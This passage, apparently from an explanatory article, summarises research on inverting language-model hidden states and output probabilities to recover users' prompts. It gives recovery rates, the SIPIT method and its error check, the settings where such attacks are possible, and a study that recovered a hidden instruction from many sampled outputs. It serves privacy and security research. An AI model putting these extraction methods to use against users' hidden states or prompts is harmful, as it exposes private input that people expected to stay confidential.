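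| Setting | Text | Maximum steps | Maximum tokens checked | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10% |
| Fast | Web text | 600 | 100 | 35% |
| Baseline | Web text | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | Web text | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

The failures come from the search, not from missing information. At some positions the optimised vector matched the hidden state closely, but the right token was not among the nearest ones. Common function words caused most of the errors because their vectors lie close to many others. Checking more tokens often fixed this, but checking the whole vocabulary would be an exhaustive search. SIPIT recovered all of the same 100 prompts in full and was about 27 to 47 times faster than the baseline and high-accuracy settings.

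The slower method has a useful test for errors. After choosing a token, it runs the model and compares the resulting state with the observed one. The total mismatch stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correctly recovered prompts, but was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of a prompt with an error. Unlike in a network with several preimages, a perfect match here identifies the true input, provided that no other token gives the same state.

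These attacks require the model's weights as well as its hidden states. Both are available in some systems, for example where a user's device runs the first layers and sends the states to a server. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that such states need the same legal protection as the text. They also argue that information a probe fails to find in the states is still there, though it may be hard to read.

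### With only the last state or the output

By the theorem, the last hidden state alone determines the prompt, but SIPIT cannot recover it from that state. Without the earlier states, SIPIT cannot confirm the first token before guessing the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. The counting argument applies only to the last state. When all positions are available, the number of stored bits grows with the prompt, and each new state only has to distinguish one token from the rest of the vocabulary.

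To predict the next token, the model normalises the last state, multiplies it by a matrix and turns the result into probabilities. Normalisation removes the average and rescales the rest, so two different states can in principle give the same probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches how to extend the theorem to these probabilities. They are still real-analytic in the weights, so for each pair of prompts it is again enough to find weights that give the two prompts different probabilities. This can be done by choosing an output matrix that gives them different most likely tokens. The training argument is unchanged, and the extension has the same limits, including the assumption of infinite precision.

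This result requires the full list of probabilities, not just the most likely token. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, and the next word was always "dog". The last hidden states were all distinct, but someone who saw only the word "dog" could not tell which passage came before it.

Many sampled responses can reveal more. Hu and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction to love a particular animal, then had it generate number sequences. In theory, with unlimited unfiltered samples, no other instruction fits the data as well as the original. From 10,000 filtered samples, their search found an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The recovered instructions were similar in meaning to the original but worded differently, so the search did not achieve the exact recovery that the theory allows.
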